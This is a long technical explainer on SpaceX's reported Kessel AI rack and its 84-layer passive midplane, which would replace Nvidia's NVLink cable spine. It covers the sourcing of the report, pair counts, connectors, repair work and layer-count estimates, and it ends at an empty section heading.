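# SpaceX's Kessel rack: an 84-layer circuit board in place of NVLink cables

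## What was reported about Kessel

Kessel is the code name of an AI computer rack that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, is reportedly developing for data centres on the ground and in orbit. The rack would hold 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic when an AI model trains or answers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack already holds the same number of these GPUs and carries the traffic between them over bundles of copper cable at the back. Kessel would instead use a single circuit board with 84 layers of copper.

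SpaceX has a use for such a rack because it is now a large AI company as well as a rocket company. It develops the Grok chatbot and leases computing capacity to Google and Anthropic. In August 2026, eWeek reported in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Is Going Exclusive With Nvidia for AI Compute* that SpaceX was aiming for roughly 10 gigawatts of capacity by late 2027.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported the news about Kessel in a post on X on the morning of 11 November 2026, Chinese time (10 November in the United States). The closest account of the post is *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化”* (2026), from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site known in English as ITHome. *只买芯片不买整机！SpaceX能如愿“去英伟达化”吗？* (2026), an article by the news service Gelonghui on the Chinese financial site 金融界, includes further quotations. Neither article names a SpaceX employee, a supplier or a document as the source.

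The main report in English, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, appeared the same day. A day later the Russian site ServerNews repeated that report and credited it in *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026). *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, closely matches the Tom's Hardware article, including an odd phrase about a "solid-state" interconnect, so the five articles amount to one source.

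SemiAnalysis, the source of the Kessel report, makes its money by selling industry data to subscribers and has been following SpaceX closely. Eight days before the Kessel post, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the firm had told its customers about SpaceX's 10-gigawatt plan six weeks before SpaceX's first earnings call. This is the firm's own account of its record, in an article that also advertises its products, but it suggests that the firm has contacts among suppliers, where news of an unusual circuit board would probably surface first. However, when SemiAnalysis wrote in July that trouble with a similar board had delayed Nvidia's larger Kyber rack to 2028, Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

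### The rack, from trays to vias

A rack is a metal frame, usually a little taller than a person, that holds computing equipment and supplies it with power and cooling. The equipment sits in trays that slide in and out like drawers. Kessel would have 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, the same numbers as Nvidia's rack. If its 72 GPUs were spread evenly, there would be four in each compute tray. Each compute tray would also hold two of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, for 36 in all. These general-purpose processors run ordinary software and keep the GPUs supplied with work.

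A "GPU" in these counts is a package, the sealed component mounted on a board. One Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon, or dies, and 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Some writers count dies instead, which probably explains why IT之家 gives Nvidia's Kyber rack 144 GPUs while 财联社 gives it 576. Nvidia originally planned to put four dies in each Kyber package.

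The largest AI models do not fit into the memory of one GPU, so engineers split a model across many. The GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and much of the time none of them can go on until the others' results arrive. NVLink is Nvidia's high-speed connection for this exchange. Inside an NVL72, a signal leaves a GPU in one compute tray and travels to a chip in a switch tray, which forwards it to a GPU in another compute tray. Engineers call the set of GPUs that share such a connection a scale-up domain. SemiAnalysis described Kessel as a "mini Kyber" because its domain is half the size, 72 packages against 144. (金融界 has "scale-out" at this point, which normally means the slower network between racks. It looks like a slip in translation.)

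Each NVLink signal travels on a differential pair, two matched conductors whose voltage difference carries the data. Noise that affects both conductors equally cancels when the receiver subtracts one voltage from the other. For example, if the transmitter puts +0.2 volts on one conductor and −0.2 volts on the other, and noise adds 0.05 volts to both, the receiver gets +0.25 and −0.15 volts, and the difference is still 0.4 volts. In a cable, the pair is two thin wires inside a common shield, while in a circuit board it is two narrow copper tracks running side by side.

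Tracks on one sheet of copper cannot cross without touching, and a rack of this size has thousands of pairs to connect, so board makers stack sheets. Each of the board's 84 layers is a sheet of copper with a pattern etched into it, and insulation separates it from the next. Not all 84 can carry signals, because designers of fast boards leave many layers as unbroken copper to shield the tracks above from the tracks below. For comparison, ServerNews puts a modern high-end server motherboard at 15 to 20 layers.

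A signal enters the board at a connector, travels down to the layer where its track runs, and comes back out at the other end. It moves between layers through vias, which are holes drilled into the stack and plated with copper so that their walls conduct.

The board is a midplane, meaning it stands upright inside the rack and trays plug into both of its faces. A backplane takes trays on one face only. In Nvidia's standard rack, all the trays slide in from the front and meet the cables at the rear. According to IT之家's account of the post, Kessel's trays would sit back to back on either side of the board. Presumably compute trays take one face and switch trays the other. Nvidia's Kyber is arranged that way, with the NVLink switches at the rear, as ServeTheHome found when Nvidia showed the design. ServeTheHome also notes that midplanes have long been used in blade servers, where designers usually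 had to cut openings in them for cooling air. A fully liquid-cooled rack can use the whole area for connections.

SemiAnalysis also called the board passive, meaning it has no chips that boost, repair or redirect signals. The nine switch trays still do the switching, and the board can't restore any strength a signal loses while crossing it. The reported M10 laminate helps limit that loss. Laminate is the copper-clad insulating sheet from which manufacturers build a board, and M10 is a trade name for a grade that absorbs very little of a fast signal.

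### Which cables go

According to IT之家, SpaceX plans to remove the NVLink cables, the copper cable modules that connect compute trays to switch trays. This change is narrower than headlines about Kessel could suggest. ServerNews, for example, opens by saying that the system gives up traditional cable connections in favour of a massive circuit board, which could be misread as meaning that the rack has no cables at all.

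In February 2026, SemiAnalysis published a parts list for the standard Vera Rubin NVL72 that puts "NVLink backplane and cabling" under one heading. Power shelves and busbars, coolant pipes, and the transceivers that link the rack to the outside network have their own headings. Nobody has reported that Kessel's board replaces any of these other parts. On the ground, at least, network cables would probably leave the rack much as they do now.

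The word "cable-less" in older coverage is not evidence of Kessel's board, because the standard rack already has smaller midplanes. NVIDIA describes a central circuit board inside each Vera Rubin compute tray that replaces the cables within that tray. eWeek could therefore call the ordinary NVL72 "cable-less" in August, three months before Kessel was publicly known, although the rack still had NVLink cables at the back. Kessel's board would replace the cables between trays.

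### Who made which claim

Almost everything in the layout above comes from SemiAnalysis, including the 72 GPU packages, the numbers of trays and their back-to-back placement, the passive board with its 84 layers of M10, and the use both on the ground and in orbit. SemiAnalysis also reported that SpaceX would buy chip packages directly from Nvidia and choose most of the other parts itself. It compared the board with an earlier plan for Kyber, which called for 156 layers of M9, the grade below M10. It reasoned that Kessel's board should be easier to manufacture because it has little more than half as many layers, although its material is more demanding.

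According to 金融界, the firm left open whether shrinking the design is enough to make a midplane practical. Some later coverage omitted this doubt about feasibility or changed it into a more general doubt about cost.

The figure of 36 CPUs is slightly less well supported. Tom's Hardware attributes it to SemiAnalysis along with the other details, but the two accounts closest to the post count only GPU packages and trays. A journalist may have filled it in, knowing that the standard rack has 36. It is still very likely right, since SpaceX would be keeping the 18 compute trays, and trays of this kind need CPUs.

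Journalists added most of the judgments about difficulty and money. ServerNews, drawing on Tom's Hardware, warns that a defect in one layer can ruin the whole board, so many finished boards may fail. It adds that dropping the cables may simplify assembly but is unlikely to make the rack cheaper to produce. The project would therefore pay off only if savings elsewhere cover the cost of the board, according to ServerNews. 财联社 observes that SpaceX would take on the risk of making all the parts work together, which Nvidia now bears. These are sensible inferences from how the industry works, but none rests on data about Kessel. Some of the coverage also uses the phrase "solid-state interconnect", which for a passive board can only mean copper tracks instead of copper wires.

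As of early December 2026, neither SpaceX nor Nvidia appears to have made any public statement about Kessel by name, but they have announced a related project. In August they said they were adapting the Vera Rubin NVL72 for the first of SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites, as Tom's Hardware reported in *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*. (SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI business.) StorageReview called the orbital part of that announcement the "more speculative half". Then on 1 December Nvidia introduced Kyber Galaxy, an NVL72 modified for space at a third of the size and weight, which TechSpot covered in *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

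These announcements confirm that SpaceX wants a 72-GPU Rubin system in orbit and that Nvidia is helping to design one. They involve the same companies, chips and destination as Kessel, but do not establish that SpaceX is developing its own rack or that the rack's board has 84 layers. Kessel and the announced space system could be the same programme or two separate designs.

### What remains unpublished

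SemiAnalysis described a rack in development, and there is no public sign yet of a finished board. No one has published the board's dimensions, price, test results or delivery date, or named the company that would make it.

The published accounts do not give the number or type of connectors, the signal speed, or how many of the 84 layers carry signals. It is also unknown whether the vias run through the full stack or only part of it, and whether the board distributes power to the trays as well as data. Secondhand accounts of SemiAnalysis's reporting do not make clear whether the racks on the ground and the racks in orbit would use identical boards.

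The standard NVL72 is the best available substitute for details about Kessel itself. If Kessel does keep that rack's GPUs and trays, its board has to make the same connections as Nvidia's copper cables, and a good deal about those cables is public.

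## The job to be replaced: what the cable spine does

The cable spine is the set of copper NVLink cables at the back of an NVL72 rack. It connects every GPU to every switch chip, so any GPU in the rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia has published more about the spine in its Blackwell racks than about the one in the current generation, Vera Rubin. The two are physically very similar, so this section starts with the Blackwell version.

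### From one GPU to another

Suppose a GPU in the top compute tray has produced 18 megabytes of results and a GPU in the bottom tray needs them. A Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink links, so the top GPU can split the results into 18 one-megabyte pieces and send one over each link.

A piece leaves the GPU as a changing voltage on the copper tracks of the tray's circuit board. At the back of the tray it passes through a connector into a cable, which carries it along the rack to a switch tray. A switch chip there reads the destination and sends the piece out again, at full strength, through the port that leads to the receiving GPU. A second cable carries it to that GPU's tray. In total, the piece crosses the spine twice and passes through four connectors. The other 17 pieces make the same trip through the other 17 switch chips.

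Each link moves 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the transfer takes about 20 microseconds, plus a short delay in the switch chips. Over a single link it would take 360 microseconds.

### Why every GPU reaches every switch chip

The rack needs switch chips because each GPU has only 18 links and 71 other GPUs to reach. If engineers wired the GPUs to each other without switches, most pairs would have no direct link.

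A Blackwell rack has 18 switch chips, two in each of nine trays, and each chip has 72 ports. As Glenn Lockwood explains in his public notes on NVLink, this lets each GPU have one link to each switch chip. Every switch chip therefore connects to all 72 GPUs, and data never has to pass through more than one of them. The network is also non-blocking, so 36 GPUs can send to the other 36 at the same time without slowing each other down. If a GPU had no link to one of the switch chips, all its traffic would have to go through the other 17.

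AI models make heavy use of this freedom. In an operation called AllReduce, every GPU sends its results to every other GPU, and a model split across GPUs in the usual way needs an AllReduce at every layer of its neural network. NVIDIA (2024) gives this example when describing the rack designs it contributed to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

NVIDIA also points to mixture-of-experts models, which consist partly of many smaller networks called experts. Engineers spread the experts over the GPUs, and the model selects a few experts for each word or fragment of a word. Nobody knows in advance which GPUs will be needed, so if some routes between GPUs were slower than others, data would often have to take the slow ones.

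A GPU that lost one of its 18 links would lose about 6% of its bandwidth. The other 71 GPUs would feel it too, because an AllReduce finishes only when its slowest member does. Losing NVLink altogether would be far worse. In Nvidia's own DGX version of the Blackwell rack, each tray of four GPUs has four 400-gigabit adapters for the network between racks, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide for that system. A GPU's whole share of that network is therefore equal to one NVLink link. (Nvidia advertises NVLink as 36 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet, but the company reaches that ratio by counting NVLink's traffic in both directions and Ethernet's in one. Like for like, it is 18 times.)

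Before the NVL72, at most eight GPUs could share an NVLink connection. Nvidia says connecting 72 and doubling the connection's speed lets a model with 1.8 trillion parameters train up to 4 times faster and run inference up to 30 times faster. These are the vendor's best-case figures, but they explain why Nvidia was willing to put thousands of cables in a rack.

### Counting the pairs

Each Blackwell link consists of four differential pairs, two for each direction, and each pair carries 200 gigabits per second. The total for the rack follows directly:

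72 GPUs × 18 links × 4 pairs = 5,184 pairs

FiberMall, a networking equipment vendor, does the same calculation, and the market research firm LightCounting also gives 5,184 cables. Nvidia usually rounds the number to "over 5,000", but we can check it from the switch end using Nvidia's documents. Nine switch trays with two chips each and 72 ports per chip make 1,296 ports, which equals 72 × 18.

The bandwidth agrees as well. Four pairs at 200 gigabits per second make 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second for each link, counting both directions. Eighteen links give a GPU 1.8 terabytes per second, and 72 GPUs give the rack 129.6. Nvidia advertises 1.8 and 130. (It also quotes 260 terabytes per second for AllReduce on the Blackwell rack, which is a different measure.)

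A "cable" in these counts is one shielded pair of wires, so the spine contains 10,368 signal wires. Each compute tray holds four GPUs with 72 pairs each, so 288 pairs leave each compute tray, and 576 enter each switch tray. Because every GPU connects equally to every switch chip, 32 pairs link each compute tray to each switch tray. There are 162 such combinations of trays.

### How Vera Rubin doubled the bandwidth

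The Vera Rubin NVL72 has a bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU and 260 for the rack, twice that of its predecessor. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), explains that Nvidia achieved this with the same number of cables by making each pair carry data in both directions at once.

Both ends of a Vera Rubin pair transmit at the same time, whereas on an ordinary pair one end transmits and the other receives. The two voltages add up on the wires, and each end subtracts the signal it sent to recover the signal from the other end. In a simplified example, end A sends 0.2 volts while a signal of 0.05 volts arrives from end B. A measures 0.25 volts, subtracts 0.2 and is left with B's 0.05.

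The subtraction has to be very accurate, because A's own signal is strongest at A, where the incoming signal is weakest. Chu and colleagues warn that even a slight delay in producing the copy for subtraction can make the link fail. Chip designers already used the method between dies less than 5 millimetres apart, and Nvidia has extended it to a copper spine with a reach of at least a metre.

The switch chips' bandwidth gives the same number of pairs. According to Chu and colleagues, the rack now has 36 switch chips, four in each switch tray, and each chip handles 28.8 terabits per second in each direction. At 200 gigabits per second per pair, each chip needs 144 pairs, so the rack needs 5,184.

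Wccftech gives the new switches a total bandwidth of 28.8 terabytes per second, eight times the 28.8 terabits above. The larger figure matches the total for a tray of four chips, counting both directions. Accounts also differ on whether a Rubin GPU has 36 links at the old speed or 18 at double speed, and Lockwood's notes contain figures for both, but the wiring is the same either way.

| | Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
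|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per rack, both directions | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Switch chips | 18 | 36 |
| Pairs from each GPU to each switch chip | 4 | 2 |
| Pairs in the rack | 5,184 | 5,184 |
| Data on each pair | 200 Gb/s, one way | 200 Gb/s, both ways at once |

Because Nvidia chose two-way signalling, Kessel's board needs fewer pairs than the 10,368 that the older signalling would require. But two-way signalling tolerates less loss.

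### Cartridges and connectors

Nvidia packs the cables into four cartridges, long upright units at the rear of the rack. An even split would put 1,296 pairs in each. The cartridges stand to the left and right of the rack's centre, according to a talk by the Nvidia engineer John Norton reported in *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* (Mujtaba, 2025).

The slides for that talk (Norton 2025, *Case Study*) show ten compute trays at the top, then the nine switch trays, then the other eight compute trays. Putting the switches in the middle keeps the cables short. Trays in this rack are about 44.5 millimetres apart, so the longest vertical run, from the top compute tray to the lowest switch tray, is about 0.8 metres. It would be almost 1.2 metres if all the switch trays were at one end.

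Nvidia also chose this spacing over the 48 millimetres of the usual Open Compute rack. The difference adds up to roughly 10 centimetres over 27 trays (Norton's slide gives about 12). Norton lists better NVLink signals as one of the benefits.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a 2024 keynote quoted by SemiAnalysis that the cables total 2 miles (3.2 kilometres), which makes the average cable about 62 centimetres long. That is plausible, based on a rough check against the tray order. If every compute tray connects equally to every switch tray, the average vertical distance between them is about 40 centimetres, which leaves 22 centimetres for bends, sideways runs and the ends of the cable.

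The weight is much less certain. Xataka On's *Nvidia’s AI Supercomputer Costs $3 Million* gives more than 66 pounds (30 kilograms) for what it calls the switch module, including the cables, but it is unclear what else that module includes. If the figure covers the four cartridges, each would weigh about 7.5 kilograms, but Lenovo describes a single cartridge as heavy and recommends that two people lift it. The full spine may well weigh more than 30 kilograms, and any estimate of the mass Kessel could save by removing it is based on weak data.

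The trays connect to the cartridges by blind mating, which means the connectors meet at the back of the rack, where the technician pushing the tray in can't see them. Rails align the tray, and latches hold it in place. Each connector on a Vera Rubin switch tray carries 72 pairs, according to Chu and colleagues, so a tray with 576 pairs needs eight. These connectors are from Amphenol's Paladin HD2 family. The set at the back of the compute boards has stayed the same since the first Blackwell racks.

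Nvidia put the total force needed to press so many contacts together at 6,000 pounds (about 2.7 tonnes), and added more than 100 pounds of steel to the rack to withstand it. If all of that force came from the NVLink connectors and were divided in proportion to their pairs, each compute tray would need a push of about 170 pounds and each switch tray about 330. Nvidia also extended the back of the frame to protect the cable supports and coolant fittings. Norton's drawings show 132 millimetres of extra depth.

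A circuit board would let SpaceX remove the cables and their housings. It would not by itself remove the mating force, because the same number of pairs would still have to pass through the tray connectors. Some of the steel may therefore have to stay, or the board's own frame may have to bear that force.

### Why Nvidia chose copper

Optical fibre can carry fast signals much farther than copper, but chips work with electrical signals, so each end of a fibre link needs a transceiver to convert between electricity and light. In the 2024 keynote, Huang said that transceivers and retimers (chips that clean up a signal along the way) would have used 20 kilowatts just to drive the NVLink spine, and that Nvidia did the job with copper "completely for free".

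A rough calculation supports the 20-kilowatt figure. A Blackwell GPU sends 7,200 gigabits per second over NVLink, which would take nine 800-gigabit transceivers. The 72 GPUs would need 648, and the switches at the other end another 648. Chu and colleagues put the power draw of a common transceiver of this type at 16 to 17 watts, so all 1,296 would draw 21 to 22 kilowatts. According to NVIDIA, the whole DGX rack uses about 120 kilowatts, so optics would have added roughly a sixth to that.

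The same calculation gives 41 to 44 kilowatts for Vera Rubin, because the bandwidth has doubled. SemiAnalysis puts the new rack's power at 180 to 220 kilowatts, so the penalty would still be about a fifth of the total. More efficient optics could reduce that share.

Only the cables are "free", because the GPUs and switch chips still use power to drive signals through them. The DGX guide and LightCounting call the cables passive, while Nvidia's account of its Open Compute contribution calls them "active". Only passive cables fit Huang's remark. Kessel's reported board is passive too, so it would keep this advantage.

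Copper also limits the machine to one rack, because fast signals fade quickly along it. An Nvidia executive told SiliconANGLE (2024) that keeping the GPUs close together allowed the company to use copper, at lower cost and with far less power than fibre. Nvidia did offer a version with the 72 GPUs split across two racks. SemiAnalysis estimated that this version, which needs active copper cables between the racks, would draw about 10 kilowatts more than the single rack.

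### What goes wrong with the spine

There is little public evidence about faults in the spine. The most direct statement comes from Chu and colleagues, who write that putting about five thousand cables into the Blackwell racks caused "non-trivial reliability failure modes at scale". They give no failure rate and don't say how many of the faults were bent pins, broken wires or bad joints. They say ten thousand cables would have made failures more likely, and give this as a reason for Nvidia's switch to two-way signalling.

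The number of cables matters because each one adds contacts that could be bad. Each of the 10,368 wires has a contact at both ends, for a total of 20,736 signal contacts. If one contact in a million were bad, about 2% of racks would have at least one bad contact. If one in 100,000 were bad, about 19% of racks would. These rates are only illustrations, but they show how good each connection has to be for a rack to reliably work the first time.

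The best documented problem is replacing a cartridge. According to Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack*, a trained technician first has to take out every compute and switch tray and disconnect the power. The technician then loosens 54 screws, lifts off a support bracket and pulls the cartridge out. Replacing one cartridge in a full NVL72 therefore means removing 27 trays and stopping all 72 GPUs.

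In Lenovo's *Install a cable cartridge to the rack*, technicians uncover the connectors one at a time, inspect each and cover it again immediately. If any connector is damaged, missing or dirty, they must not use the cartridge. They slide the new cartridge along guide rails, fit the bracket over four pins and tighten the 54 screws in a set order with a torque screwdriver. Then they put all the trays back, and every tray connector has to mate again, so a repair to one cartridge can cause new damage elsewhere.

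Nvidia's best-known figure for assembly labour concerns cables inside the compute tray, not those in the spine. Huang said in January 2026 that the time to assemble a tray had fallen from two hours to five minutes, which Chu and colleagues attribute to automation and to removing the tray's internal cables. Those cables scratched easily, and workers often damaged their ends. There is little reason to expect the same saving from a board that replaces the spine. The signals that moved onto a circuit board inside the tray are also slower, at 64 gigabits per second in each direction against 200 for NVLink.

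Still, the example is encouraging for a board, because Nvidia found that replacing hand-fitted cables could save enough to cover the cost of better circuit-board material. Replacing the spine with a board would remove thousands of separate cables and the joints at their ends, though pins could still bend where trays plug in. Some repairs could also become more expensive, since a bad pair in the spine means replacing one of four cartridges, while a bad pair in a single board could mean replacing the whole board.

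### What a replacement has to do

The following requirements assume that Kessel runs all 72 Rubin GPUs at full NVLink speed. They are based on the design of Nvidia's rack and the calculations above, and SpaceX may have chosen different ones.

- **Connections:** 5,184 differential pairs, with 32 between each compute tray and each switch tray, so that every GPU reaches all 36 switch chips.
- **Speed:** 200 gigabits per second in both directions at once on every pair, including the longest. In Nvidia's rack the longest vertical run is about 0.8 metres. Kessel's trays sit back to back, so its distances will differ.
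- **Power:** none in the interconnect itself, if the board is to match passive copper.
- **Mating:** connectors that line up without anyone seeing them, and a structure that stays straight under a total force of up to about 6,000 pounds.
- **Repair:** a way to find a bad pair and replace the part that contains it, preferably with less work than taking out 27 trays.

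## Laying out the board: why it needs so many layers

Kessel's board would have to connect each of 18 compute trays to each of 9 switch trays with 32 differential pairs, or 5,184 pairs in all. Cables can take almost any route because insulated wires can cross, but copper tracks on the same layer can't cross, and each layer fills up quickly.

### What fills a layer

An old puzzle asks for lines from three houses to gas, water and electricity with no crossings, and it has no solution on a flat sheet. Kessel's designers face the same puzzle with 18 houses and nine utilities. Graph theory gives a limit: if lines run only between two kinds of point, and there are V points altogether, at most 2V − 4 lines fit without crossing. For 27 trays that is 50 lines per layer. The board needs 162 tray-to-tray connections, so it would need at least four signal layers even if its tracks had no width. (This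 treats each tray as a single point that tracks must go around.)

Suppose each track is 0.14 millimetres wide, with a gap of 0.18 millimetres between the two tracks of a pair. The pair is then 0.46 millimetres across. Pairs also need space between them to limit crosstalk, which is signal leaking from one pair into another. *Backplane PCB Design*, a guide from the component distributor LCSC, gives a rule of three spacings between pairs. If that means three times the gap within a pair, it adds 0.54 millimetres, and each pair takes up 1 millimetre of the layer's width.

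Connector holes take up more room. A hole that runs through the whole board blocks tracks on every layer, including layers its signal doesn't use. Designers also leave a clearance around each hole in the ground layers, and Electronic Design's *Achieve Higher Backplane Density* notes that some midplanes need wide clearances. Molex's *Impulse 112G Backplane Connector System* lists spacings of 4 millimetres between pairs and 2 millimetres between columns. At those spacings, a block of 72 pairs, eight high and nine wide, covers 32 by 18 millimetres.

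Tracks also have to get out of the block. Amphenol says a 144-pair Paladin HD connector needs six signal layers for this, with up to two pairs on each layer. That makes sense if the connector has 12 rows of pairs and two rows can leave on each layer. Altium's *PCB Routing Strategies for High Layer Count Stackups* gives a similar rule for the pins under a chip, where one layer can serve two rows if a track fits between pins.

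Finally, signal layers need ground layers between them. *High-Speed Router with Backplane Using Multi-Diameter Drilled Thru-Holes and Vias*, a patent application by Goergen and Hunt (2012), puts each signal layer between two ground layers. Neighbouring signal layers can share the ground layer between them, so 10 signal layers need 11 ground layers. Boards that also distribute power need more layers. Another patent, *Method of fabricating a high-layer-count backplane*, calls for at least four power layers of thick copper.

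### Trays at right angles or parallel

The number of tracks the board needs depends on how the trays face each other. If the 18 compute trays lie flat on one side of the board and the nine switch trays stand upright on the other, every compute tray crosses every switch tray once, giving 162 crossings. If each crossing has a connector on both faces of the board, the two connectors can share the same plated holes, and a signal goes straight through the board without using any track.

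Each crossing has plenty of room for 32 pairs. On a board 450 millimetres wide and 800 tall, each crossing gets about 50 by 44 millimetres, and 32 pairs at Molex's spacings would cover 12% of that. Electronic Design describes a single connector module that handles 72 pairs at a crossing, and Amphenol advertises 144 pairs within a slot one rack unit (44.5 millimetres) high.

Trays at right angles may not need a board between them. Lockwood notes that in Cray's EX supercomputers, compute blades plug directly into switch blades at right angles to them. Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* describes the same idea and warns that it makes it harder to reach the cards and route cooling air.

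The drawback for Kessel is that the long tracks would move into the trays. An upright switch tray would have to be 800 millimetres tall to meet all 18 compute trays, nearly twice the width of a standard tray. It would need 18 connectors where Nvidia's has eight, and its four switch chips would have to reach all of them. (Standing the compute trays upright instead would not work at their present thickness, because 18 of them need 800 millimetres and Norton gives the rack a width of 600.)

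If the trays on both faces are parallel, most signals have to travel along the board. A signal from the top compute tray, for example, may have to reach a switch tray near the bottom. With all the trays lying flat, the longest vertical run would be about 0.56 metres if the nine switch trays were grouped in the middle, or 0.73 metres if they were spread over the full height. Both are shorter than the 0.8 metres in Nvidia's rack, where the switch trays share a stack with the compute trays.

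None of the published accounts of Kessel specifies whether the trays on opposite sides of the board are parallel or at right angles to each other. IT之家, 财联社 and ServerNews all describe trays back to back around a central board, which fits both arrangements. The best clue is SemiAnalysis's phrase "mini Kyber", but the evidence about Kyber is mixed. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia calls Kyber's board the "orthogonal backplane", which suggests trays at right angles. Yet Lockwood's photographs of the 2025 prototype show both compute and switch blades standing upright, and Lockwood concluded that the board between them must contain some sophisticated routing.

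The connector count on the 2026 version also suggests that the board has to route signals between blades. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis review of the company's spring announcements, expect each switch blade to have three connectors for each midplane. A midplane has 18 compute blades on its other face. If the blades crossed at right angles and connected straight through, each switch blade would need 18 connectors there. With only three, tracks in the board have to bring the signals together. "Orthogonal" may simply describe a board that stands at right angles to the trays plugged into it.

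The reported 84 layers are also hard to explain if signals go straight through. Kessel therefore more likely uses parallel trays, though the reports are not conclusive.

A midplane does not necessarily replace every NVLink cable. Patel and colleagues write that short copper cables inside Kyber's switch blades connect the chips to the midplane, because the distance is too long for tracks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin switch tray does not use such cables, according to Chu and colleagues. It is unknown whether Kessel's switch trays would use them.

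### A worked example

Backplane designers often start with a rough plan of the routes. As LAMSIM Enterprises' *Backplane HLD White Paper* explains, they use it to work out how many routing layers they need and how much space to leave between connectors. A similar plan for a board like Kessel's can use assumed dimensions and parallel trays lying flat.

Draw a horizontal line across the middle of the board, with nine compute trays above it and nine below. Each switch tray has 576 pairs, divided equally among the compute trays, so wherever the switch tray sits, half of its pairs come from the other side of the line. The number of pairs crossing the line is therefore:

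9 switch trays × 288 pairs = 2,592 pairs

Moving the switch trays makes the tracks shorter or longer but doesn't change this number.

The number of signal layers depends on the width available to those pairs. Each of the four GPUs in a compute tray has a block of holes for 72 pairs, and so does each of the eight connectors on the switch tray behind it. If each block is 18 millimetres wide and the blocks from the two faces sit side by side, the twelve blocks take up 216 millimetres. On a board assumed to be 450 millimetres wide, reserving another 34 millimetres for power and coolant leaves 200 millimetres clear. At 1 millimetre per pair, each layer carries 200 pairs across the line, so 2,592 pairs need 13 signal layers. With 14 ground layers, the board has 27 layers.

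If N pairs cross the line, each pair needs a width p, and the clear width is W, then the number of signal layers S is N × p ÷ W, rounded up. The board needs 2S + 1 layers in total, not counting any power layers.

| Assumption | Clear width | Width per pair | Signal layers | Signal and ground layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 mm | 1 mm | 13 | 27 |
| No holes or openings | 450 mm | 1 mm | 6 | 13 |
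| Pairs twice as far apart | 200 mm | 2 mm | 26 | 53 |
| Half the clear width | 100 mm | 1 mm | 26 | 53 |
| One-way signalling, 5,184 pairs at the line | 200 mm | 1 mm | 26 | 53 |
| Pairs three times as far apart | 200 mm | 3 mm | 39 | 79 |

The calculation leaves out sideways runs, but these can be short. Chu and colleagues show that every connector on Nvidia's switch tray has 18 pairs to each of the tray's four chips. That is enough for nine GPUs, so two connectors can serve all 18 GPUs in the same position across the compute trays. A designer who kept this scheme could divide the board into four vertical strips, one for each GPU position, and almost no tracks would need to leave their strip. Where tracks still block each other, Goergen and Hunt move some pairs to another layer through extra vias partway along.

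Adding four power layers to the last row of the table gives 83, and since manufacturers almost always build boards with an even number of layers, the total becomes 84. The calculation shows that 84 layers is plausible for this job, and that 5,184 pairs could fit on far fewer if crosstalk and space were not a problem. The match is not evidence that Kessel's pairs are 3 millimetres apart, because other combinations give the same result, such as a clear width of 100 millimetres with 1.5 millimetres per pair.

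Crosstalk is probably one reason the board needs so many layers. On ordinary links, designers can put outgoing and incoming signals on separate layers, which keeps the strong signals leaving a chip away from the weak ones arriving. On a Vera Rubin link, every pair carries both, so each pair's weak incoming signal has strong outgoing signals next to it. The simplest remedy is to space the pairs farther apart. SpaceX may also want a narrower board to save space in a satellite, and that would leave less clear width on each layer.

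Real boards can also need far more layers than this kind of count suggests. Nvidia's switch board has 576 NVLink pairs between its connectors and chips, and at 1 millimetre each they would fit across a tray-wide board on two signal layers. Chu and colleagues put the actual board at 32 layers. That board also has to power the chips and reach the closely spaced pins beneath them, which a passive midplane doesn't, but the gap is still a reason not to treat 27 as a forecast.

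### Why 72 GPUs should need fewer layers than 144

If 144 GPUs share one board of the same width, twice as many pairs cross its middle. The starting case then needs 26 signal layers instead of 13, and 53 layers in total instead of 27. Ground layers double along with signal layers, but power layers don't have to, so the smaller board should have slightly more than half as many layers as the larger one.

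The reported figures of 84 and 156 layers fit this explanation well, since 84 is 54% of 156. They also fit a simple formula of one layer per GPU plus 12 others: 72 + 12 is 84 and 144 + 12 is 156. Some straight line will fit any two numbers, but this one has the form the explanation predicts, a small fixed number of layers plus an amount that grows with the GPU count.

But the Kyber rack Nvidia showed in March 2026 has two midplanes. According to Patel and colleagues, each midplane serves 18 compute blades with four GPUs per blade, and each GPU uses 72 pairs. Each board therefore carries 5,184 pairs, 2,592 of which cross the middle, the same numbers as on Kessel's board. By this count, Kessel's board should need about as many layers as one of Kyber's, so halving the number of GPUs doesn't explain the difference in layer count.

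The 156-layer plan may belong to a version of Kyber with a single board, since Patel and colleagues caution that Nvidia would redo the prototype's design for its Rubin Ultra chips. Or 156 may be the total for two boards, since Tom's Hardware cites trade analyses that give Kyber's midplane 78 layers, half of 156. In that case, Kessel's board would have six more layers than each of Kyber's, and SemiAnalysis's argument that fewer layers make it easier to manufacture would be much weaker. The public figures are too inconsistent to show which explanation is right. For example, I-Connect007 reports up to 104 layers for a group of Rubin boards that includes a midplane.

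### Keeping everything in line

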